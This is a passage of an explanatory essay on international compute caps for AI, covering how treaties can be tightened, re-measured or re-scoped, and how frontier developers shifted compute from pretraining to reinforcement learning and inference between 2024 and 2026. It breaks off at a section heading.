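# Can treaties be revised as fast as AI scaling methods change?

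## Compute caps and the three ways an agreement can be revised

Under an international cap on AI development, states would agree that nobody under their jurisdiction may build an AI system with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but no states have concluded one. Like older agreements on ozone-depleting chemicals, weapons technology and nuclear goods, a cap has to name what it limits, and industry can change what it does after the text is settled. AI developers make systems more capable by adding computing power, but they can add it at different stages of a system's life, and since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024 they have shifted it between stages quickly. A cap written for one stage then needs revision. Whether it remains effective depends on whether states can revise it before developers and governments come to rely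 on what it left out.

### Where the compute goes

In AI, "compute" means computing power, counted here in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set in stages. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. It is a useful example because Meta published more about its training than most developers do about theirs.

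Pretraining comes first. Meta's engineers ran the model over an enormous quantity of text. At each point the model predicted the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training procedure then shifted the parameters slightly so that the prediction would have been better. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, set out the usual arithmetic. A prediction costs about two operations per parameter and the correction about four more, so

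training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, this comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A more detailed calculation that accounts for the very long texts in part of the training data gives a figure only 6% higher.

Everything after that is post-training. One part is fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. Erben and colleagues estimate that this took roughly 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama, only about 1% of the pretraining figure, though they had to guess one of the inputs.

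Reinforcement learning (RL) is another part of post-training. To make a model better at mathematics, for example, a developer has it write many attempts at each problem, checks the answers with a program, and trains the model to make the successful attempts more likely. Both writing the attempts and training on them use compute, and the total can be large. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. If Meta had divided its compute in the same proportion, post-training would have taken about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 27 times the fine-tuning figure. Erben and colleagues admit that they probably would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

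Inference is running the finished model. It needs only the prediction step, which takes two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from Llama takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Meta would have to serve 47 billion such answers before inference used as much compute as pretraining. Two hundred million people asking ten questions a day would request that many in under a month. For widely used systems, total inference can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to the law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

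A user or developer can also use more compute on a single question, by letting the model reason at length or by asking many times and keeping the best answer. A hundred attempts of 20,000 tokens each would use 2,000 times as much compute as the plain answer. Answering about 23 million questions this way would use as much compute as Meta used for pretraining.

### What a cap counts, and what it leaves free

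*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposed agreements, separates strict thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. A compute cap is a strict threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to superintelligence development, has drafted a cap that would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta used 38 times that much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B.

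Limiting what AI systems can do would be more natural than limiting compute, but MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that developers learn a system's capabilities only after training it, and by then it may be too late. Developers can, however, estimate a system's training compute in advance. Meta, for example, could do so because it already knew how many parameters and tokens it planned to use.

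Outsiders can also check the total with a second method, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the fraction of peak speed achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At an assumed 40% of peak speed, those chips would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector with a cloud company's usage records could do this calculation without seeing the model. Across 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when proposed limits are a factor of ten or more apart.

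Compute also tracks cost, so a high cap affects only the richest developers, and it tracks capability, though loosely. More pretraining compute reliably lowers a model's error in predicting unseen text, but it is harder to infer from compute what the model can do in practice. The relationship also changes over time, because better algorithms and data get more out of each operation. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and expects newer data to show a faster fall. A fixed cap therefore permits more capable systems every year.

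A pretraining-only cap limits the compute used for pretraining but not for RL or inference. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pretraining run, so drafters could adopt such a cap almost by accident. If the cap had been set just above Llama's pretraining compute, Meta could have pretrained the same model and then used ten times that much compute on RL without breaking any rule.

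The same article reports that many post-training methods bring gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. For inference, *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training FLOP when a model answers in one pass may take only 10²⁴ when the model samples repeatedly or reasons for longer. That hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, but even a tenfold saving would put a developer well under most caps. The survey also found that none of the existing training-compute regimes it compared imposed duties on inference.

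A less obvious drawback of capping only one stage is that it weakens outside checks. Records of chip use show how many operations took place but not their purpose. Erben and colleagues say that such records cannot separate one technique's share from another's, so they advise regulators not to exempt particular techniques. Under a pretraining-only cap, an inspector who finds a busy data centre has to establish which stage the chips were used for, which requires details of architecture and data that developers guard closely.

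### Tightening, re-measuring and re-scoping

Suppose a group of states has capped pretraining at 10²⁵ FLOP per model. Their later changes could take three forms.

Tightening changes the number or date of a limit on something the agreement already covers. For example, the parties might lower the cap to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP from January 2030. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that cut offsets only one year's progress, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) accordingly concludes that mechanisms tied only to training compute will need continuous adjustment. The parties can also raise the number. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) models an agreement as a ceiling that states raise in steps once they have met agreed conditions. For the European Union's reporting threshold, Erben and colleagues see more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower the number,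 and society's adaptation and regulators' limited staff as reasons to raise it. They suggest reviews twice a year.

Re-measuring changes the unit or formula. If developers turned to networks with one-bit parameters, the 6 in the training formula could fall as low as 0.16, which Erben and colleagues calculate from the energy such operations use. A model with as many parameters and as much training text as Llama would then count as 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵, and would fall below the cap. The parties could respond by counting each one-bit operation as a full-precision operation, though Erben and colleagues prefer to count the operations actually performed. A more ambitious version would express the cap in "effective compute", which adjusts operations to the efficiency of a base year, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. The cap would then tighten automatically, but researchers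 have no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

Re-scoping brings a new category of thing or activity under a limit. For example, the parties might add a separate cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on RL, or a ceiling on the compute a developer may use to answer one question.

Whether a revision requires re-measuring or re-scoping depends on the agreement's original wording. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the training operations shrinks the total by a factor of more than 500. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the state of the system at that moment and would have been of little use for training another. If an agreement limited "training compute", a technical committee could reach the same result by clarifying the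 counting rule. If it limited "pretraining", RL would fall outside the text however the committee counted, and only re-scoping could bring it in. The drafters therefore determine which kind of revision will be needed later, probably before anyone knows what the new method is.

### Consent, and why a new category is the hardest change

International law binds states to what they have accepted. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the parties to a treaty must perform it in good faith, and an amendment does not bind a party that stays out of it unless the treaty provides otherwise. A state that accepted a cap on pretraining has therefore not accepted one on RL. If the treaty contains a procedure for changing numbers or counting methods, each state agreed to that procedure when it joined, and the parties can tighten or re-measure the cap without going back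 to every parliament. Re-scoping creates a new obligation, which each state normally has to accept separately. States that decline stay under the old text. The United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties lists this as a drawback of ordinary amendments, because different regimes then operate under one treaty. With an AI cap, a single large state with enough chips could keep the gap in coverage open for everyone by declining the amendment.

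Ratification is the act by which a state establishes internationally its consent to be bound by a treaty. Where a treaty requires ratification, a signature does not establish that consent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The time between signature and ratification lets governments seek approval at home and pass the necessary laws. Consensus means that a decision passes only if no participant formally objects, so each has a veto. Many treaties therefore require the parties to try for consensus but allow a two-thirds or three-quarters majority vote as a last resort. Binding rules are legal obligations between states. Under a non-binding arrangement, governments make a political promise and apply it through their own regulations, so they can skip ratification, but they have no legal claim against a member that does nothing.

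The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has both a slow and a fast procedure, which the United Nations handbook reproduces. For an amendment, the parties must hold a conference at which a majority votes in favour and nobody votes against, and then every state that voted in favour must ratify. No deadline applies to that last step. For administrative or technical changes to certain parts of the treaty's protocol, the clock is fixed:

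- The treaty organisation's director-general has 60 days to evaluate the proposal.
- Its executive council has 90 days to make a recommendation.
- If the council is in favour, silence from all parties for another 90 days counts as approval.
- The change takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it.

That makes 420 days, or about fourteen months, if everyone uses the time allowed and nobody objects. The treaty has never entered into force, so this timetable is untested.

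Drafters can soften the rule about fresh consent. Under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, a change to most annexes binds all parties six months after notification, except those that refuse in writing. An AI agreement could list the capped stages of development in such an annex, and parties could then re-scope the caps by editing the list. But Kyoto's negotiators restricted new annexes to lists, forms and other descriptive material. They kept the full amendment procedure for Annex A, which lists the gases covered, and Annex B, which sets each country's emissions target. Changes to Annex B also require the written consent of the country concerned. Governments still required fresh consent for the parts that determined how much they had to do, and a state asked to put RL on an editable list would have the same reason to hesitate.

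### Revision time and the test it has to pass

Revision time runs from the first public sign of a gap to the day national rules close it. It divides into five stages.

1. Noticing: officials come to recognise that a published technique or product gets round the agreement.
2. Proposal: a party or the agreement's staff formally submits a text.
3. Decision: the parties negotiate the text and adopt it.
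4. Entry into force: enough states ratify, or a fixed waiting period ends.
5. National implementation: governments put the change into rules that developers must obey.

As a sum:

revision time = noticing + proposal + decision + entry into force + national implementation

Each stage starts when the previous one ends, so no month is counted twice. The fourth term is close to zero in a non-binding arrangement, and treaty parties can shorten it by agreeing to apply a change provisionally during ratification, which the Vienna Convention allows. The fifth and last term varies by country, and is zero if a government has its domestic rule ready on the day the international change takes effect. For an AI cap, the slowest country with large data centres matters most, because developers can rent computing power across borders.

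A second clock starts at the same public sign. Entrenchment is the point at which states can no longer close an uncovered route at acceptable cost, because developers have built data centres and products around it and governments have come to depend on the results. A revision succeeds only if

revision time < time from first public sign to entrenchment

In a hypothetical case, officials need 6 months to notice the gap, 6 to produce a proposal, 9 to reach a decision, 12 to ratify it and bring it into force, and 6 to write national rules, for a total of 39 months. If entrenchment takes 48 months, the parties finish 9 months early. If it takes 24, they finish 15 months late, and they would still be 3 months late without the 12-month ratification stage.

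Real figures for the right-hand side, the time to entrenchment, are harder to find, but some of the developments that contribute to it can happen quickly. Erben and colleagues warn that new training approaches may emerge in less than a year. Finke cites a frontier data centre built in about four months and a planned gigawatt-scale site that would take twelve. A new technique and a new data centre could both arrive before the test-ban treaty's fast procedure had run its 420 days, though neither amounts to entrenchment. Developers may also have a head start, since most of them publish little about how they divide their compute between stages. If a company builds on an uncapped method for a year before outsiders hear of it, part of the time to entrenchment has passed before the first stage of revision can begin.

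## How quickly frontier AI changed what it scales, 2024 to 2026

Until September 2024, a pretraining-only cap would have covered almost all the compute used to train a language model. Most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. More pretraining had improved models so reliably that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave each whole-numbered GPT model about 100 times the training compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed this pattern, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* That is 26 times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI broke the pattern because it had found something cheaper to scale than pretraining.

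### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

The first public sign of this change was o1-preview, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had used RL to teach an ordinary pretrained model to work through long chains of steps before answering. It had probably been doing this privately for some time. OpenAI keeps secret which of its models were built from which, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives 2023 or 2024 as its best guess for when such training began.

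The full version, o1, did far better than its likely predecessor GPT-4o on doctoral-level science questions and competition mathematics. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* points out that OpenAI did not get this gain by using much more training compute. An inspector who counted only pretraining operations would probably have seen little difference between the two models.

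OpenAI announced its next model, o3, in December 2024 and released it the following April. At the announcement it showed a chart on which the final o3 had ten times as much training compute as o1. The presenters did not explain which compute they meant, but Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* infers that it was the compute for RL. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, yet it scored around 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model trained with that little compute in total would have done very badly on AIME, so the chart must have excluded pretraining compute.

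In January 2025, four months after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1, which scored very close to o1 on benchmarks. DeepSeek published much more about its methods than OpenAI had, so outsiders could estimate that R1's reinforcement learning (RL) used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, cost about $1 million, and involved generating and learning from roughly 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining the underlying model took about five times as much compute, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Leading companies often spent tens of millions of dollars on pretraining one model, and Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* concluded that they had room to raise their RL budgets by several orders of magnitude.

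Companies that followed needed even less compute for RL. Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B and used about 10²³ FLOP on RL, under 1% of the pretraining compute. It scored about as well as R1 and o1. Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4-reasoning took less than 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on chains of reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft had used chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI therefore warns against judging the scale of a model's RL from its scores. The warning also applies to treaty drafters, since a separate cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on RL would have allowed R1 and both later models.

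### When RL caught up with pretraining

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that AI companies were all still spending little on reinforcement learning. He said raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were hurrying to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

Growth at that speed could not last, because RL compute would soon match the rest of the budget. In May 2025, Epoch AI assumed that frontier RL compute was near R1's level and would keep growing tenfold every three to five months. The largest training runs then used a little over 10²⁶ FLOP. Growing from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP to 10²⁶ is an increase of about 170 times, or 2.2 tenfold steps, which would take 7 to 11 months at that pace. Counted from R1's release, RL compute would have reached the scale of the largest runs between August and December 2025.

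xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced something like parity slightly ahead of that schedule. Its release post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), dated 9 July, describes a cluster of 200,000 chips running RL "at pretraining scale". The company also said that it had used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, a figure that Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, took as further evidence of a general move into post-training.

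xAI gave no FLOP figure for "pretraining scale" and may have meant a similar number of chips running for a similar number of weeks. Much of RL consists of generating text, and chips doing this often wait for data to arrive from memory, so they perform fewer operations per hour than in pretraining. Equal chip time would then leave RL some way behind in FLOP, the unit a cap would use. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* judged that RL had almost caught up in Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. July 2025 is a reasonable but early date for rough parity at one company.

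OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, on 7 August (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5*, 2025). Epoch AI thinks it very likely that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model from February. Epoch's explanation is that post-training budgets were small, so tripling one cost little, and with the new methods this was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, pretraining spending falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million.

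That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. RL experiments on a larger model are slower and more expensive, and good training problems take months to assemble. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI took a smaller model and did as much RL on it as it could before the release.

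The estimate is an inference, since OpenAI published neither total. Transformer's report of it relies on Epoch, so it isn't independent support. The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Under a cap applied to each model separately, compute would have appeared to fall in a year when the company's total use rose.

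Epoch predicted in the same article that OpenAI would soon go back to larger training runs, because once post-training made up a large share of the budget, tripling it would cost nearly as much as tripling everything. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes on AI, instead expected most further gains from reasoning models to come from longer reasoning at inference, which no cap on training would count. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* used OpenAI's benchmark results to compare RL with inference, and found that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically took 10,000 times more RL compute. A developer that starts with RL at 1% of pretraining can multiply it by 100 before the two are equal, but the next factor of 100 would require 100 times the pretraining budget.

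### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Developers could have moved their compute without getting much for it. The most careful check on whether capability really sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which appeared in April 2026 and used four measures:

- The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score.
- The 50% time horizon, from the independent evaluator METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Epoch took its logarithm, so that a steady doubling appears as a straight line.
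- A mathematics index pools several sets of problems, from school competitions to research-level questions.
- An index based on WeirdML V2 covers programming tasks on which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools.

For the mathematics index Epoch had to put easy and hard tests on one scale. It assumed that

probability that a model answers a question correctly = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Epoch then chose the abilities and difficulties that best reproduced the recorded answers, and did much the same for WeirdML.

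It fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line, which means steady progress. The most dramatic was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Another was two unrelated straight lines, one through the reasoning models and one through all the others.

Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later data, because a flexible curve can always fit past data more closely than a straight line. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured their error over the following six months. It then moved the cutoff forward one observation at a time, repeating the test until the end of the data, and ranked the curves by average error. Epoch also tried four ways of choosing which models to include, and tested whether dropping a single model or a short stretch of data would change which curve ranked first.

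On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, a constant pace predicted badly, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, however, one straight line fit best. This may be because developers had not aimed their recent RL at such restrictive conditions. Alternatively, the test may have missed a break in the trend, since WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

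The acceleration is well supported, but the evidence that reasoning models caused it is weaker. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch separated the two groups of models after the fact. More RL, more inference compute and visible chains of reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, and the study cannot separate their effects. The three measures that sped up also focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to apply.

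Looking at companies separately gives better evidence. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the break of 2024 was a break at OpenAI, whose pace on the ECI roughly doubled in the middle or later part of that year. Anthropic's pace shows no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If both companies sped up when they adopted large-scale RL, as nostalgebraist suspects, the method took about a year to spread from one leading American developer to another, even though DeepSeek had published a working version after four months.

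### The second turn

By late 2025 RL had most of the industry's attention. On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. The figures suggest that the bigger change at OpenAI in 2026 came in pretraining. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them showed competitors where OpenAI stood, and justified it by the urgency of shared safety measures, which could include limits on the loss itself.

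OpenAI took a fixed sample of its own program code that it had kept out of training and had each base model (a model as it stands after pretraining) predict it token by token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it had given to "chocolate". Doing this for every token, taking natural logarithms and averaging gives the loss:

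loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gives the correct token a 40% chance has a loss of 0.92 on it. According to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 averaged about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%. These small differences add up because they apply to every token the model writes.

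Two days later METR published an analysis of the figures, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It plots the models' loss by date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model.

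A dozen or so points are not many for estimating two slopes and a breakpoint. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR has since widened the estimated ratio to between four and ten, depending on how the trend is drawn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. OpenAI also changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, it may account for some of the flat stretch before 2026. The later fall would be harder to explain that way unless the tokens changed again.

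If the break is real, one possible cause is that AI systems now do much of the research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating this, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises its assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. However, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Another explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic only began large-scale RL a year after OpenAI, which would account for the same doubling. Neither explanation extends easily to OpenAI's loss, because RL comes after pretraining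 and does not affect it, and evidence of faster research at one company is only suggestive about another.

Within days of METR's analysis, a LessWrong user offered a more ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that the delayed gains then arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and Spud appeared around March 2026, at the bend in METR's chart. On this account, OpenAI kept acquiring chips during the delay, so once it fixed its pretraining problems it could apply the accumulated research and move to larger runs in quick succession. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, long enough for another run, which usually takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to have proved any of this,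 but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out.

The published numbers fit this account well. A fall of 0.022 a year over the three to four years before the break totals 0.07 to 0.09, and the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08. METR's first line therefore averages one early improvement with a long plateau. Mowshowitz reads the chart the same way, finding little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and new gains from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-4.5 is the exception, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5. OpenAI had a base model in early 2025 that its main line did not match again until 2026, and chose to put its RL into smaller models. These losses are also the best available check on Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. They don't prove that GPT-5 used less compute, since data and algorithms also affect the loss, but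 they are what one would expect if it had.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in early December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less distinctly than OpenAI's. It suggested that this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before then, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

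If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow when the backlog runs out. Pachocki expects the opposite, and writes that an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as early as 2027. The losses measured on the next few base models should help show which account is right. Raschka argues that pretraining never stalled and had only become boring. He would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show directly how much of the fall came from additional compute.

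The general capability indices have no matching break in 2026. METR published a possible reason on 5 December, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models differ in how well they predict the next token, which the loss measures, and in how much they gain from writing many tokens before they answer, which the loss doesn't measure. Progress of the second kind raised benchmark scores while the loss was nearly flat. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that o3 scored far higher than GPT-4o at about the same loss. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's overall pace may not have changed much in 2026, even though the source of its progress did.

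### Did the scaling method change twice?

A scaling method changes when developers put most of their additional compute into a different stage and their models become more capable as a result. The first change, to reinforcement learning (RL), meets this definition. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while RL compute grew about tenfold from o1 to o3 and tenfold again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Capability improved faster over the same period.

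The evidence for 2026 is thinner. Loss can fall because of better data and algorithms as well as more compute, and OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train its new base models. Larger pretraining runs are the most likely explanation, given Epoch's forecast and the chips OpenAI had accumulated. But developers did not replace RL with more pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal loss. Their ECI scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight reasoning models, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, roughly half of recent progress came from outside pretraining.

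2026 probably counts as a change in where the extra compute went, but it did not introduce a new method. A cap on pretraining alone would have covered it from the start, while the 2024 shift required a change to the cap's scope.

| Event | Date | Months after o1-preview | How firm is the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public sign: OpenAI releases o1-preview | September 2024 | 0 | Firm |
| OpenAI announces o3, with about ten times o1's RL compute | December 2024 | 3 | Date firm; Epoch AI inferred that the compute was for RL |
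| First replication: DeepSeek releases R1 | January 2025 | 4 | Firm |
| Rough parity of RL with pretraining: xAI releases Grok 4 | July 2025 | 10 | Release firm; parity is an estimate, and Epoch AI's growth rates allow dates up to December 2025 (15 months) |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5, probably with less training compute than GPT-4.5 | August 2025 | 11 | Release firm; compute is an estimate |
| Return of pretraining: OpenAI's loss begins to fall faster | February 2026 | 17 | Estimate, from METR's fitted breakpoint |
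| OpenAI publishes its loss figures | November 2026 | 26 | Firm |

The table shows when outsiders could have seen each change, but developers moved earlier. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, perhaps a year before o1-preview. METR's breakpoint is also based on release dates. If a large pretraining run takes three or four months and is followed by post-training, the compute behind the models of February and March 2026 was already in use in autumn 2025, only a few months after Grok 4. Outsiders did not have the numbers to measure this shift until November 2026.

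## Moving capability to uncapped stages, and when the move becomes hard to reverse

When OpenAI and its rivals moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL), no treaty was pushing them. RL was simply cheaper. A pretraining-only cap would give developers a second reason to move, and the result would be arbitrage: they would gain the restricted capability by a route that the rules do not cover. Makers of ozone-depleting chemicals and buyers of nuclear parts have both switched to products that the rules left out. For AI, the argument has four premises:

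1. Developers can buy capability at more than one stage.
2. A cap on one stage raises the relative return on the others.
3. Developers respond by moving their compute.
4. After a while, the move becomes costly to undo.

### Buying capability at another stage

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, put a rough exchange rate on pretraining and inference. Earlier studies had suggested that using ten times as much inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pretraining. Ord takes a value inside that range, counting in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

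effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP and then runs it with 10,000 times the usual inference, the extra inference is worth 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. The model should therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The lowest rate in the range gives 10²⁶, and the highest gives 10²⁸. That spread is too wide for setting a cap, but even the low figure is ten times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

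Ord also explains that the trade has limits, because many techniques for using inference reach a plateau where more compute brings no further gain, and getting past one takes substantial research. With a model at GPT-4's level, a developer might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute. But plateaus can move quickly. OpenAI showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. The gains also vary by task, and are largest where a program can check the answer or where a person would need a long time to work it out.

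Another limit is that the developer has to run the extra inference again for every answer. Suppose Meta could not train a successor to Llama 3.1 405B with ten times the compute, and ran Llama for longer instead. At Ord's rate, it would need about 27 times as much inference per answer to match the successor. If 200 million people each asked ten short questions a day, the extra inference would take little more than a week to exceed the training compute saved. Replacing training with inference therefore takes far less compute for a small number of important tasks than for a mass-market product, and those tasks may be the ones that worry governments most.

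A developer can avoid spending the extra compute repeatedly by using inference during training. The developer lets a model search or reason at length, trains the next model to produce the improved answers directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way, and Ord thinks the method could allow very rapid progress if it worked for language models. The compute used to generate the answers would not count toward a cap that covers only pretraining.

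*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to stay under a training threshold. The last column here applies the savings from each to a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect | Compute it could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Keeps training a finished model that is below the threshold | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original compute | Slightly over 10²⁵ FLOP |
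| Model reuse | Trains a new model with help from an existing one | Saves up to about tenfold | Up to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model and continues training | Saves 20% to 76% | 1.25 to 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Extra inference | Uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference | Saves about a hundredfold | About 10²⁷ FLOP |

Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments behind these estimates were done for other purposes. Their inference figures fit Ord's exchange rate, but Villalobos also co-wrote one of the studies Ord used, so the agreement adds little support for that rate.

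The fine-tuning estimate is the most outdated. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. If regulators had applied the same rule to RL, they would have counted the RL compute for DeepSeek's R1, which was about 20% of its pretraining compute, but not for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which scored about as well as R1 with less than 1%.

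*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) defines the "pretraining frontier" as the level of capability that developers can reach by scaling up pretraining alone. While the best models sat at that level, regulators could concentrate on a few companies running a few enormous training jobs. Once developers use other methods to go beyond it, regulators have more actors and activities to follow. Caputo was writing when pretraining seemed to be reaching its limits, and the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 has made that part of the argument out of date. The term is still useful for describing the effect of a cap on pretraining, which would slow the pretraining frontier. The gap between that frontier and the best models would be a measure of what the cap was missing.

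### Whether RL still pays when pretraining stops

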